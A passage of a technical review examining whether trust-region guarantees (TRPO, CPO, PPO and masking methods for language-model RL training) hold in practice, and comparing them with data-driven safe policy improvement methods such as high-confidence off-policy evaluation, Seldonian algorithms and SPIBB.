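In an unstable training run, Qi and colleagues found that up to 0.5% of updates involved a token whose probability under the trained policy was more than 0.5 below its probability when sampled. By Pinsker's inequality, each such difference implies a KL divergence of at least 0.5, about 170,000 times the Pinsker-marginal threshold. These measurements include the effects of learning as well as the software mismatch.

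Li and colleagues track the gap between the two programs' average log-probabilities for each response. Positive and negative differences cancel in this average, and a response can have a small gap even when one token has a very large divergence. The measure helps us notice when a run is drifting, but we can't use it in any of the bounds.

### What masking can guarantee

The method in *Trust Region Masking* calculates the KL divergence at every token of each sampled response. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the method leaves the whole response out of the update, so the maximum divergence in the remaining responses stays within the threshold.

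The theorem's error limit holds only if the divergence is below the threshold in every context that the policies can reach, including contexts that appear in no sampled response. Masking removes responses from the training data but leaves the two policies unchanged. The check also happens before the gradient step, so it doesn't cover the resulting policy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the theorem that the error limit is valid only if the condition holds everywhere, in which case no response exceeds the threshold and the mask removes nothing. They also note that a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that the masked surrogate is close to the full one, because the few rejected responses can have very large probability ratios.

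They suggest testing the condition by the acceptance rate, and recommend keeping that rate above 70%. Strictly, a single rejected response disproves the condition. Even a rate of 100% is only weak evidence for it, because a batch can contain none of the rare violations, just as it can contain none of the rare states that determine ε.

Longer responses are also less likely to pass the test. If violations occur independently at each token and 70% of 4,096-token responses pass, only 24% of responses four times as long will pass. Li and colleagues therefore propose variants that average over the response. One limits the average size of ρ_t − 1, with a recommended threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. Even if every response met the 0.03 threshold, the error limit at 4,096 tokens would be about 246.

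Another result in the paper drops the condition on unseen contexts:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ masked surrogate change − B − r − D

Here r is the share of rejected responses, D is the total variation distance between complete responses, and B limits the error on the accepted ones. Rejecting 30% of responses reduces the guaranteed improvement by 0.3, which few updates could make up for. To obtain B without the condition, Li and colleagues use a mask that limits every sampled token's log-ratio. If all tokens are at the limit, B is below 1 only when the limit is at most 0.00028. With a limit of 0.01, B is about 6×10¹⁷.

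The paper doesn't calculate a certified improvement for any update. Its experiments use a threshold of 0.05 on the maximum KL divergence, which is 500 times the value in the table. At 4,096 tokens, the best error limit this threshold alone supports is about 2,580.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an early change affects more of the response than a late one. In the quadratic bound, a change at token t has a coefficient proportional to T−t, the number of tokens still to come. A uniform threshold applies the same limit to every token, regardless of its position.

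Their method, CPPO, gives each token a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the response to w_min at the end. The weighted total variation distance at any token may be at most h. In addition, the weighted average over every opening stretch of the response may be at most b, which is smaller than h. The error limit is

2T(T−1)hb/w_min

With a uniform threshold and no budget b, every token could reach h, and the limit would be 2T(T−1)h². The budget replaces one factor of h with b. The budget has to hold for every prefix of the response because an average over the whole response would let the policy make all its changes early, where they do the most damage.

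For a 1.7-billion-parameter model with up to 8,192 tokens per response, Mao and colleagues set h = 0.15, b = 0.015 and w_min = 0.8. The error limit is then about 377,000, roughly an eighth of the 3.0 million for the uniform threshold. Both h and b would have to be about 600 times smaller to bring it down to 1. A version in their appendix that respects the cap of 1 on total variation gives about 490 with equal weights.

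The implementation also doesn't fully enforce the theorem's condition. To save memory, it tracks only the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and treats the rest of the vocabulary as a single outcome. This distance can be smaller than the true one, and Mao and colleagues state that it doesn't provide the exact guarantee. The mask also blocks only updates that would push a token's probability further away. Because all tokens share the network's parameters, updates from other tokens can still move that probability past the limit.

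### Whether the bounds predict stable training

A vacuous bound could still be useful if runs with smaller error limits were more stable. Li and colleagues tested several masks on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. The table compares the outcomes of those tests with the smallest error limit that each criterion would support at 4,096 tokens if every response satisfied it (own calculations).

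| Largest KL divergence allowed | Average KL divergence allowed | Error limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no limit | 2,580 | stable |
| no limit | 0.001 | 366 | stable |
| 0.1 | no limit | 3,660 | failed |
| no limit | 0.002 | 518 | failed |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 517 | stable |

One run with an error bound of 2,580 was stable, while another with a bound of 518 failed. With the average already limited to 0.002, also limiting the maximum to 0.1 hardly changes the error bound, but training failed without the second limit and succeeded with it. The size of the bound therefore doesn't predict the outcome, although tightening either criterion on its own did help.

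Mao and colleagues compared the maximum and average versions on four models. The average version scored higher on all of them, even though Li and colleagues argue that controlling the maximum is essential. On the largest model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the average version solved 49.0% of competition problems and the maximum version 20.3%. A standard method that clips probability ratios solved 38.2%. The maximum version may have done poorly because it tends to reject long responses, but the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

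Qi and colleagues tested a more qualitative prediction. Their bound measures distance from the policy that generated the responses, whereas many training programs recalculate the old probabilities with the training software and measure distance from those. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Their own method, DPPO, blocks an update if a token's distribution has already moved too far and the update would move it further. As the theory would lead us to expect, DPPO reached nearly perfect scores when it measured distance from the policy that generated the responses, but collapsed when it used the recalculated probabilities.

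Another of their tests shows how far the useful thresholds are from the certified ones. They started with an unstable method and blocked only those updates on poorly rewarded responses where a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. Even if these thresholds limited α everywhere, the quadratic penalties at 4,096 tokens would be 8.4 million and 21.5 million, respectively, and a reader could not tell from these values that the first threshold would work and the second would fail.

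Mao and colleagues tested the role of position by shuffling CPPO's thresholds among the tokens in each response. The model learned less well than when the strictest thresholds came first. This supports the prediction that early changes matter more. It is weaker evidence for the bound's exact form, because CPPO's weights fall only from 1 to 0.8, while the bound's coefficients fall almost to zero.

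## What the algorithms do in practice

The programs that people run under the names TRPO and CPO don't perform the updates that the theorems cover. They take far longer steps than the theorems certify, and they estimate the quantities in the formulas from a batch of data. Even so, Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". To judge whether the theorems explain this, we need to know which of their conditions the programs keep, and what happens when someone removes the trust region. (Figures without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

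### From the theorem to the code

The table lists the main departures. The last row covers proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO and the usual starting point for training language models.

| What the theory uses | What the program does | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty with a calculated coefficient | Sets a fixed limit δ | Weaker: the return may fall, but by a limited amount |
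| The largest KL divergence over all states | Limits the average over visited states | Weaker: only the CPO version of the bound applies |
| An exact solution to the update problem | Solves a linear and quadratic approximation | None, if a line search checks the result |
| Exact advantages and averages | Estimates them from one batch | Void, unless the error has a known limit |
| An update that can meet the cost limit | Takes a recovery step when none can | Weaker: the bound starts from the current cost |
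| The true cost | Constrains a higher, "shaped" cost (CPO) | Kept, with a safety margin |
| A limit on divergence | Clips probability ratios (PPO) | Void |

Schulman and colleagues chose a fixed δ partly because they found it hard to pick a penalty coefficient that worked reliably. Achiam and colleagues gave the guarantee for the fixed-δ version two years later, in their Proposition 1.

Solving for the update approximately does limited harm, because the proof of Proposition 1 works for any policy whose surrogate change isn't negative and whose average divergence is at most δ. The policy doesn't have to be the best one in the trust region. TRPO treats the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, and it can estimate the curvature from only 10% of the batch. Its line search then starts with the longest step that this approximation allows and shortens it until the surrogate improves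 and the divergence is within the limit. Without the line search, according to Schulman and colleagues, TRPO occasionally takes steps "that cause a catastrophic degradation of performance". CPO's line search also checks the surrogate cost.

These tests use the same batch that selected the step, so an error that makes a bad step look good also helps it pass. The error is then multiplied by the effective horizon, which is 200 steps at CPO's γ of 0.995. Underestimating the new policy's average cost advantage by 0.01 therefore underestimates its expected cost by about 2, a fifth of the limit in the Circle task for the four-legged "ant" robot. Achiam's correction for such errors requires a bound on their size in every state, which we don't have for a neural network.

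Achiam and colleagues had this problem with their more complex robots. Their first estimates of the cost advantages gave full weight to costs observed far in the future. This greatly exaggerated the constraint gradient, "which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps". They then gave each further step about half the weight of the one before, so the estimates relied more on a network's predictions. They chose this setting by trying three values, because the theorem does not determine it.

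PPO drops the divergence limit. For each sampled action, it divides the new probability by the old one and clips this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. Once the probability of a good action has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) explains why clipping doesn't keep the ratio within these limits. All ratios start at 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step, whose size depends on the optimizer. If that step takes a good action's ratio past 1.2, the sample's gradient becomes zero and doesn't push the ratio back.

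Perfect clipping wouldn't give a useful guarantee either. If every ratio in every state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, α could still be 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the TRPO theorem would then allow a loss of 396ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, that bound is vacuous unless ε is below about 0.25.

### Whether training runs respect the trust region

Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid and compared successive policies throughout training. TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit. PPO also kept it small, although nothing in PPO limits it directly. But in PPO runs, the largest probability ratio regularly exceeded 1.2, the only limit PPO was designed to enforce. The results were similar on data that the updates had not used.

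These agents used the best settings from a search, which selected learning rates that produced high rewards. Those learning rates also kept the average divergence small. This is some evidence that successful training requires small policy changes, but the learning rate did much to keep those changes small, an effect usually credited to clipping.

In the search, TRPO performed best with a δ of 0.04 for a simulated walker, 0.07 for the humanoid and 0.13 for the hopper. At γ = 0.99, Proposition 1 allows losses of 2,800ε, 3,700ε and 5,050ε for these values, compared with 1,400ε at the original δ of 0.01. All three are even further from the certified region than the original limit.

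There is much less evidence on whether the average divergence can stand in for the maximum. Schulman and colleagues compared the two only on cart-pole, using a six-parameter policy and five runs of each version. The version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, but they concluded that the two constraints have a similar effect. A policy with six parameters can't easily change a lot in a rare state without also changing in others, so the experiment is weak evidence about large networks.

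In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether the surrogate predicts the true return, starting with the estimates it depends on. With about 2,000 steps of data per update, a common choice, the estimated gradient was only weakly correlated with one computed from ten million steps, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The network that predicts returns fit its training targets well, but its predictions on new data from the walker were off by about 50%.

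Early in training on the humanoid task, the surrogate and the true return rose and fell together. Later, a step that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. When Ilyas and colleagues used far more data, TRPO's surrogate again followed the true return much more closely.

The theorem's penalty covers errors caused by a change in the visited states, and more data from the old policy can't remove these errors. More data did remove most of the mismatch, so the change in visited states was probably a minor cause, even at settings where Proposition 1 allows a loss of 3,700ε. The main cause was sampling noise, which Proposition 1 leaves out. Schulman and colleagues used between 50,000 and a million steps per update for their simulated robots, so noise may have affected their experiments less.

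Even with the larger samples, PPO's surrogate remained misleading late in training, when its steps pointed toward lower returns. Ilyas and colleagues don't explain why PPO agents improve anyway.

### What accounts for the rewards

PPO usually scores higher than TRPO, and researchers had attributed this to clipping. Engstrom and colleagues found nine changes besides clipping in the standard PPO implementation that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards, normalizing observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They tested the algorithms with and without these changes, training at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

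| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extras raised the score of both algorithms on every robot. Without them, PPO and TRPO performed about equally on the walker and the hopper. With them, TRPO scored 28% higher than PPO on the humanoid, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once both use the same extras is therefore too strong for the humanoid.

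PPO without clipping, shown in the last row of the table, scored 13% lower than standard PPO on the walker, 6% lower on the hopper and slightly higher on the humanoid. Its tuned policy learning rates were between 5 and 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO, so the learning rate, rather than clipping, limited its steps. The experiment shows that clipping is dispensable, but it doesn't show that the size of the policy change is unimportant.

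### How often CPO exceeds its limits

In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks and generally held it there. They compared it with a primal-dual method, which penalizes cost with a weight that it raises after violations. In the Circle task with the ant, the agent learned to run after about 350 updates, but the penalty weight rose too slowly and the cost rose sharply above the limit. CPO calculates the weight from scratch for every update and avoided this spike.

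These results are good evidence that CPO can control costs, but they're a weak test of its guarantee. The curves are averages over five or ten runs, so low costs in some runs can hide a violation in another. In every task but one, the curves also show the shaped cost, which includes predicted risk, instead of the true cost. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted risk as a margin because they expected approximation errors to cause violations. In a separate comparison, they found that shaping generally improved compliance with the true limit, and they describe CPO without it as "nearly constraint-satisfying".

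A margin matters because CPO targets the cost limit whenever higher costs would bring higher rewards. If its cost estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, about half of those policies will exceed the limit.

Later tests were less favorable to CPO. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring whether agents respect safety limits during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to compare several constrained algorithms in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) summarizes their results as showing that Lagrangian methods, which apply an adjustable penalty to constraint violations, did better than CPO. Lagrangian methods have no violation bound for individual updates, so CPO's bound gave it no advantage in this comparison.

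*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that CPO failed to meet the limit in all four test tasks, and noted that Ray and colleagues had reported the same problem. The tasks included versions of Circle, the task on which CPO had originally done well. CPO might have done worse this time because it lacked the safety margin that cost shaping provides, but the comparison didn't test this.

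The 2023 paper and *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) both attribute the violations to approximation errors. Such errors are a plausible cause, but violations could also occur with exact calculations, since Proposition 2 allows large violations at CPO's settings.

Some tests use a stricter standard than CPO's theorem. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) tested agents on a task where a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards. Its proposed method took no unsafe actions, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods took some as they learned. All the agents received 40 samples of rewards and safety values in advance. Because CPO limits an average cost, individual unsafe actions don't show that it exceeded its limit.

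Other tests are too lenient to check the guarantee. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks report only the cost of the final policy. An algorithm can do well on this measure even if it violated its limit for most of training, whereas CPO's main guarantee applies to every update. Ray and colleagues had proposed averaging the cost over all of training instead.

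Recent descriptions of CPO still disagree about what it guarantees. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states that CPO never exceeds its limit by more than a second-order error, "keeping training safe". This overlooks the size of that error's coefficient and the measured violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more cautiously describes CPO as solving an approximate problem and recommends additional safeguards when training and using physical systems.

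Researchers who design new methods also expect violations. *CSPO* (2026) compares its algorithm with CPO and ten other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, and one of its main questions is how quickly an agent returns to the limit after exceeding it. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. The abstract of *Embedding Safety into RL* claims "constraint satisfaction throughout training" for this method, but the experiments it reports reduced violations without eliminating them, so C-TRPO, like CPO, falls short of its guarantee in practice.

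### Whether the theorem identifies the right quantity

One defense of the theorems is that their constants don't matter. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the switch from a penalty to a fixed δ as a way to absorb an unknown constant into the learning rate. This view has a mathematical basis, because for small steps the surrogate is nearly linear and the KL divergence nearly quadratic, so changing the penalty coefficient or δ changes only the length of the update and not its direction. The theorem would then be useful for identifying which quantity to limit, even though the limit would have to be set by experiment.

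Ilyas and colleagues are more skeptical and conclude that the theoretical framework is "often unpredictive of phenomena arising in practice". The guarantee certifies only tiny steps, so it can't explain why much longer ones succeed. The humanoid measurements suggest that it also doesn't account for the main source of error.

An experiment relevant to both views in the TRPO paper compares TRPO with natural gradient, an older method that moves in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty coefficient. Schulman and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for natural gradient and kept the best. Natural gradient did well on the two easier problems, but the hopper and the walker never learned to move forward with it, whereas TRPO solved all four problems.

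Since the direction was the same, the difference came from how each method set the step length. With a fixed coefficient, the divergence between successive policies varies as the gradient grows and shrinks, while TRPO keeps it near δ. This supports controlling KL divergence, but it gives less support to the theorem itself, which uses a penalty. Unlike the fixed coefficient, the theorem's coefficient would change with ε from one update to the next, but the steps would be too small for a practical test.

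### Divergence limits in language-model training

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) allows a more direct comparison between clipping and a divergence limit. It replaces clipping with a KL limit on every token when training language models.

For each token in a sampled response, TROLL compares the new model's next-token probabilities with those of the model that wrote the response. If the divergence between them is within a set limit, TROLL leaves the new probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, the training objective uses the closest distribution that meets the limit, which is a blend of the old and new ones. Clipping discards a token's gradient once its probability ratio passes the clipping limit, but TROLL can still learn from that token.

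A model such as Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, too many to store for every position. TROLL therefore keeps at most the 64 most likely tokens and the sampled one. Usually 5 to 10 tokens cover 99.999% of the probability.

The table shows the percentage of 1,024 held-out mathematics problems that two models solved after training. The training methods differ mainly in how they estimate advantages. GRPO, for example, compares several responses to the same problem.

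| Training method | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 | 38.9 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 32.4 | 35.3 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 9.3 | 39.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 32.3 | 38.0 |

TROLL did better than clipping in all ten comparisons. With GSPO, which normally uses one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token, training collapsed with clipping but not with TROLL. On a broader set of mathematics problems, using TROLL instead of clipping raised Qwen3-8B's score by only one percentage point with GRPO and lowered it by 0.3 points with Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, Becker and colleagues report gains of 7 to 18 points. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch between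 sampling and training software is worst.

TROLL and clipping restrained about the same share of tokens, so TROLL's advantage doesn't come simply from restraining more of them. But the two methods differ both in how they measure distance and in whether they keep the gradients of restrained tokens, and either difference could explain the improvement.

The probability ratio and KL divergence differ most as measures of distance for unlikely tokens. A ratio limit of 1.2 lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. A KL limit that allows the rise from 50% to 60% would let the 1% token rise to about 4%. Becker and colleagues found that TROLL preserved more variety in the models' output than clipping did, as we might expect if the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further.

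Becker and colleagues also varied the KL limit. A stricter limit slowed learning without changing the final result, while a looser one led to worse results. We'd expect this pattern if divergence is a sensible quantity to control. They also tested GPG, a method with no clipping. It was unstable until they added the KL limit, after which it was stable and performed about as well as GRPO with TROLL. They call these results preliminary, and a lower learning rate might also have helped, as it did for PPO without clipping.

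Even so, no improvement theorem applies to TROLL. The KL limit applies to the blended distribution in the training objective, but the network generates the next batch of responses, and its output can lie outside the limit. An extra term in the objective pulls the network back toward the blend but does not guarantee that it stays within the limit. The limit also covers only the contexts in sampled responses, and the known bounds for long responses become vacuous even at very small divergences.

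If the theorems gave the right divergence limit up to a constant factor, we should be able to use them to adjust the limit from one task to another. They imply that longer horizons need stricter limits. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (2018) criticizes TRPO because its limit allows the same policy change for short and long episodes. The paper proposes measuring divergence over whole episodes, so that the trust region shrinks as episodes get longer.

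The published settings don't follow the theorems' scaling. CPO's effective horizon was twice as long as TRPO's, yet δ was 0.01 for both. Under Proposition 1, with ε unchanged, δ would have to fall to 0.0025 to keep the possible loss at the same share of the range. The best values of δ that Engstrom and colleagues found also differ by a factor of three between robots with the same γ. Differences in ε could in principle explain this, but ε is unknown for all three robots, so the theorem can't be used to predict the right δ for a fourth.

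## Guarantees computed from data instead of worst cases

The trust-region theorems depend on ε, which nobody knows for a neural network policy. The main alternative is to estimate the new policy's return or cost from recorded episodes and calculate how wrong the estimate could be. Such a bound holds with a stated probability, often 95%, over the randomness in the data. (Figures without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

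### Running the new policy

The simplest test is to run the new policy and average the results. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and n independent episodes have an average return of m, Hoeffding's inequality gives

true expected return ≥ m − √(ln(1/p)/(2n))

with probability at least 1−p. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes. The formula contains no discount factor, ε or policy distance, so the number is the same for a small grid and a humanoid robot. A margin of 0.001 takes 100 times as many episodes.

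Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of returns. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, about 270 episodes are enough, using the usual normal approximation for averages. Comparing a new policy with an old one takes more data because both averages are uncertain. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the difference to within 0.01 takes about 30,000 episodes of each policy.

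For rare violations, we can count episodes instead of averaging returns. If a policy violates a safety rule in a fraction q of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in n episodes is (1−q)ⁿ. After 3,000 clean episodes, we can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.1%. One violation in those 3,000 episodes would raise this limit to 0.16%. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one in a million episodes would take three million clean ones.

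In CPO's Point-Gather task, which has a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, Proposition 2 is vacuous for almost any realistic ε_C. With data from one batch of about 3,300 episodes under the new policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives the average number of bombs per episode to within 0.17. If hits are rare and independent, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.01, which is small enough to tell whether the policy meets its limit. But this test requires running the policy before knowing whether it is safe, and a policy that hits one bomb per episode would hit about 3,300 during the test.

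### Estimating a policy from old data

Importance weighting avoids this risk by using episodes from the old policy. It multiplies the return of each episode by

w = product over all steps of π′(a|s)/π(a|s)

so that episodes the new policy would produce more often count for more. The weighted average is correct in expectation for any new policy, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take. The difficulty is its variance.

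Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Episodes lasted only 20 steps and returns lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion (10^9.4). The largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was around 316, and the average was 0.191. The table shows the 95% confidence lower limits that four inequalities gave for the new policy's return.

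| Inequality | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| The paper's new inequality | 0.154 |

The first two lower bounds are vacuous, since no return can be below 0. The new inequality caps every weighted return at a threshold chosen in advance from a small part of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and the inequality no longer has to allow for values in the billions.

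Thomas and colleagues also applied the method to choosing advertisements, using a simulator trained on data from a company's website. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086. The method needed two million episodes to show at 95% confidence that the new policy was better. That is practical for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, which could use the result to decide whether to switch policies. Showing the same thing by running the new policy directly would have taken about 33,000 episodes with the empirical Bernstein inequality, assuming clicks are roughly independent.

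### How variance grows with length

Suppose an old policy chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, and a new policy chooses left with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The squared factor averages 1.04, so the squared weight averages 1.04ᵀ over T steps. The variance of the weight is 1.04ᵀ − 1, which is about 1.2 at 20 steps, 50 at 100 steps and 10¹⁷ at 1,000 steps.

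The table shows how many old episodes are needed for a standard error of 0.01 if half of all episodes earn a return of 1, whatever the agent does. A direct trial needs 2,500 episodes at every episode length. The middle column uses a smaller change, from 50% to 57%, about the largest a KL limit of 0.01 allows in a single state.

| Steps per episode | Change from 50% to 57% | Change from 50% to 60% |
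|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,900 | 8,500 |
| 50 | 10,700 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 200 | 240,000 | 13 million |
| 500 | 82 million | 1.6×10¹² |
| 1,000 | 1.3×10¹² | 5×10²⁰ |

A trust-region update of ordinary size is therefore easy to evaluate this way from old data over 20 steps but impossible over 1,000. This variance grows exponentially with the horizon, while the trust-region penalties grow only as a power of it. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some additional assumptions, exponential growth is unavoidable for weights of this kind.

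The problem may also not show up in the data. Over 1,000 steps with the larger change, a typical weight is about one billionth, although the average weight is 1. Extremely rare episodes with enormous weights bring the average up, and a realistic batch contains none of them, so the estimate is close to zero. A lower limit on return that is too low only blocks a good update, but an estimate of cost that is too low is dangerous because it makes a harmful policy appear to have almost no cost.

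One remedy is to weight individual states instead of whole episodes. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses the ratio between how often the new and old policies visit each state, which removes the product over time. But these ratios must be estimated, which requires predicting which states the new policy will visit, and that is also the source of the surrogate error. Another remedy is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that neither remedy reduces the variance in every problem, and derives conditions under which they do.

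### Propose a policy, test it, or change nothing

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning algorithm around such tests. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return and a maximum probability of error. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches the training set for one candidate policy with a high estimated return that also seems likely to pass the test.
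3. It calculates a lower confidence limit on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. It returns the candidate if this limit is at least the minimum, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The split matters because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck. If twenty unacceptable policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

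Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the limit. The inequality from their earlier paper is strictly valid but conservative. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by repeatedly resampling the data. The t-test and the bootstrap need less data, but their error rates can exceed the chosen level.

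The tests covered a 4×4 grid with episodes of at most ten steps, mountain car, and an advertising problem based on another company's data. The allowed error rate was 5%, and the minimum return was set to an estimate of the starting policy's return. On mountain car, the strict version found an improvement from 900 episodes, and the bootstrap version from as few as 50. No version wrongly accepted a policy on the grid or advertising problems, and the share of policies wrongly accepted on mountain car was below 0.6% for every version.

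These error rates are well below the allowed 5%, but the advertising result comes from only ten runs of each version. If we count each run as one trial, zero errors in ten is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 26%.

Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration on the grid. It would have needed more than the 1,400 episodes shown in their plots to change the policy even once while keeping its guarantee. Testing candidate policies on data produced improvements within 1,400 episodes.

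Repeated updates raise the risk of accepting a bad policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of ever accepting one was at most twice the chance for a single update. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to k times the single-update chance for k updates. At 5% per update, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. By Hoeffding's inequality, splitting a total risk of 5% over the 200 updates in the earlier policy-gradient example takes 2.8 times as much data for each test as allowing 5% per update.

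### Letting the user define harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalized the method from low returns to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − p

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g is positive when that solution has the behavior the user wants to prevent. The algorithm returns "no solution found" when the data don't support a safe choice. An algorithm that relies on an approximation such as the t-test is called quasi-Seldonian.

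Strict guarantees required far more data than approximate ones in the tests. On an artificial problem of predicting job applicants' ability without favoring one group, the strict version needed around 300,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time. The approximate version needed about 10,000 and still kept its error rate below the allowed level.

The reinforcement learning test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A policy consisted of two settings in a formula for the insulin dose before each meal, and each episode was one day. A physician supplied a range for both settings. The algorithm could narrow that range to one of 27 smaller ones, but only with 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common.

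In 200 trials, the algorithm never chose a range that made low blood sugar more common. By the zero-failure calculation, its error rate is below about 1.5%. The algorithm began to return new policies often after about 75 days of data, and always returned one after about 180. A version without the safety test also needed around 75 days before 95% of its choices were safe, so the test caused little delay in this problem.

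The algorithm avoided the variance problem because of how the data were collected. The simulated patient used a random pair of settings from the physician's range each day, and each candidate covered a quarter of that range. The algorithm evaluated each candidate on the days whose settings fell inside its quarter, weighting those days equally. This amounts to a direct trial of every candidate. The physician's range included settings that caused frequent low blood sugar, so the patient spent some days on them.

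### Staying with the old policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that estimates the environment's transition probabilities from old data and looks for the best policy in the estimated environment. It uses no importance weights. If the data contain fewer than N examples of an action in some state, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old one did.

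The theory also sets a value for N. To ensure that the optimal policy in the estimated environment loses at most ζ compared with the old policy, with probability 1−p, every action in every state needs

N = 8V²/[ζ²(1−γ)²] × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/p)

examples, where V is the largest possible return, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The main experiment used a 5×5 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, so V is 1. The old policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. For a loss of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, N is about 8.2 million, or 820 million steps of data in total.

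In their experiments, Laroche and colleagues used values of N between about 5 and 20. SPIBB's theorem allows values this small, but with a weaker guarantee. At N = 20, the guarantee limits the loss to about 128, minus any improvement in the estimated environment, although no policy can lose more than 1.

SPIBB still performed well. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new data and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. With N = 20, even these were at least as good as the old policy on average. Ordinary learning from the same data often produced very bad policies because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice. These results support the rule of staying with the old policy where data are scarce, but not the theorem's constant, just as TRPO's results don't support the size of its penalty.

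Later work reduced the data requirement but didn't make it practical. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) split each random transition into a chain of two-way choices, so that N grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. For the 5×5 grid, their first method roughly halves the logarithm in the formula, but the requirement is still in the millions.

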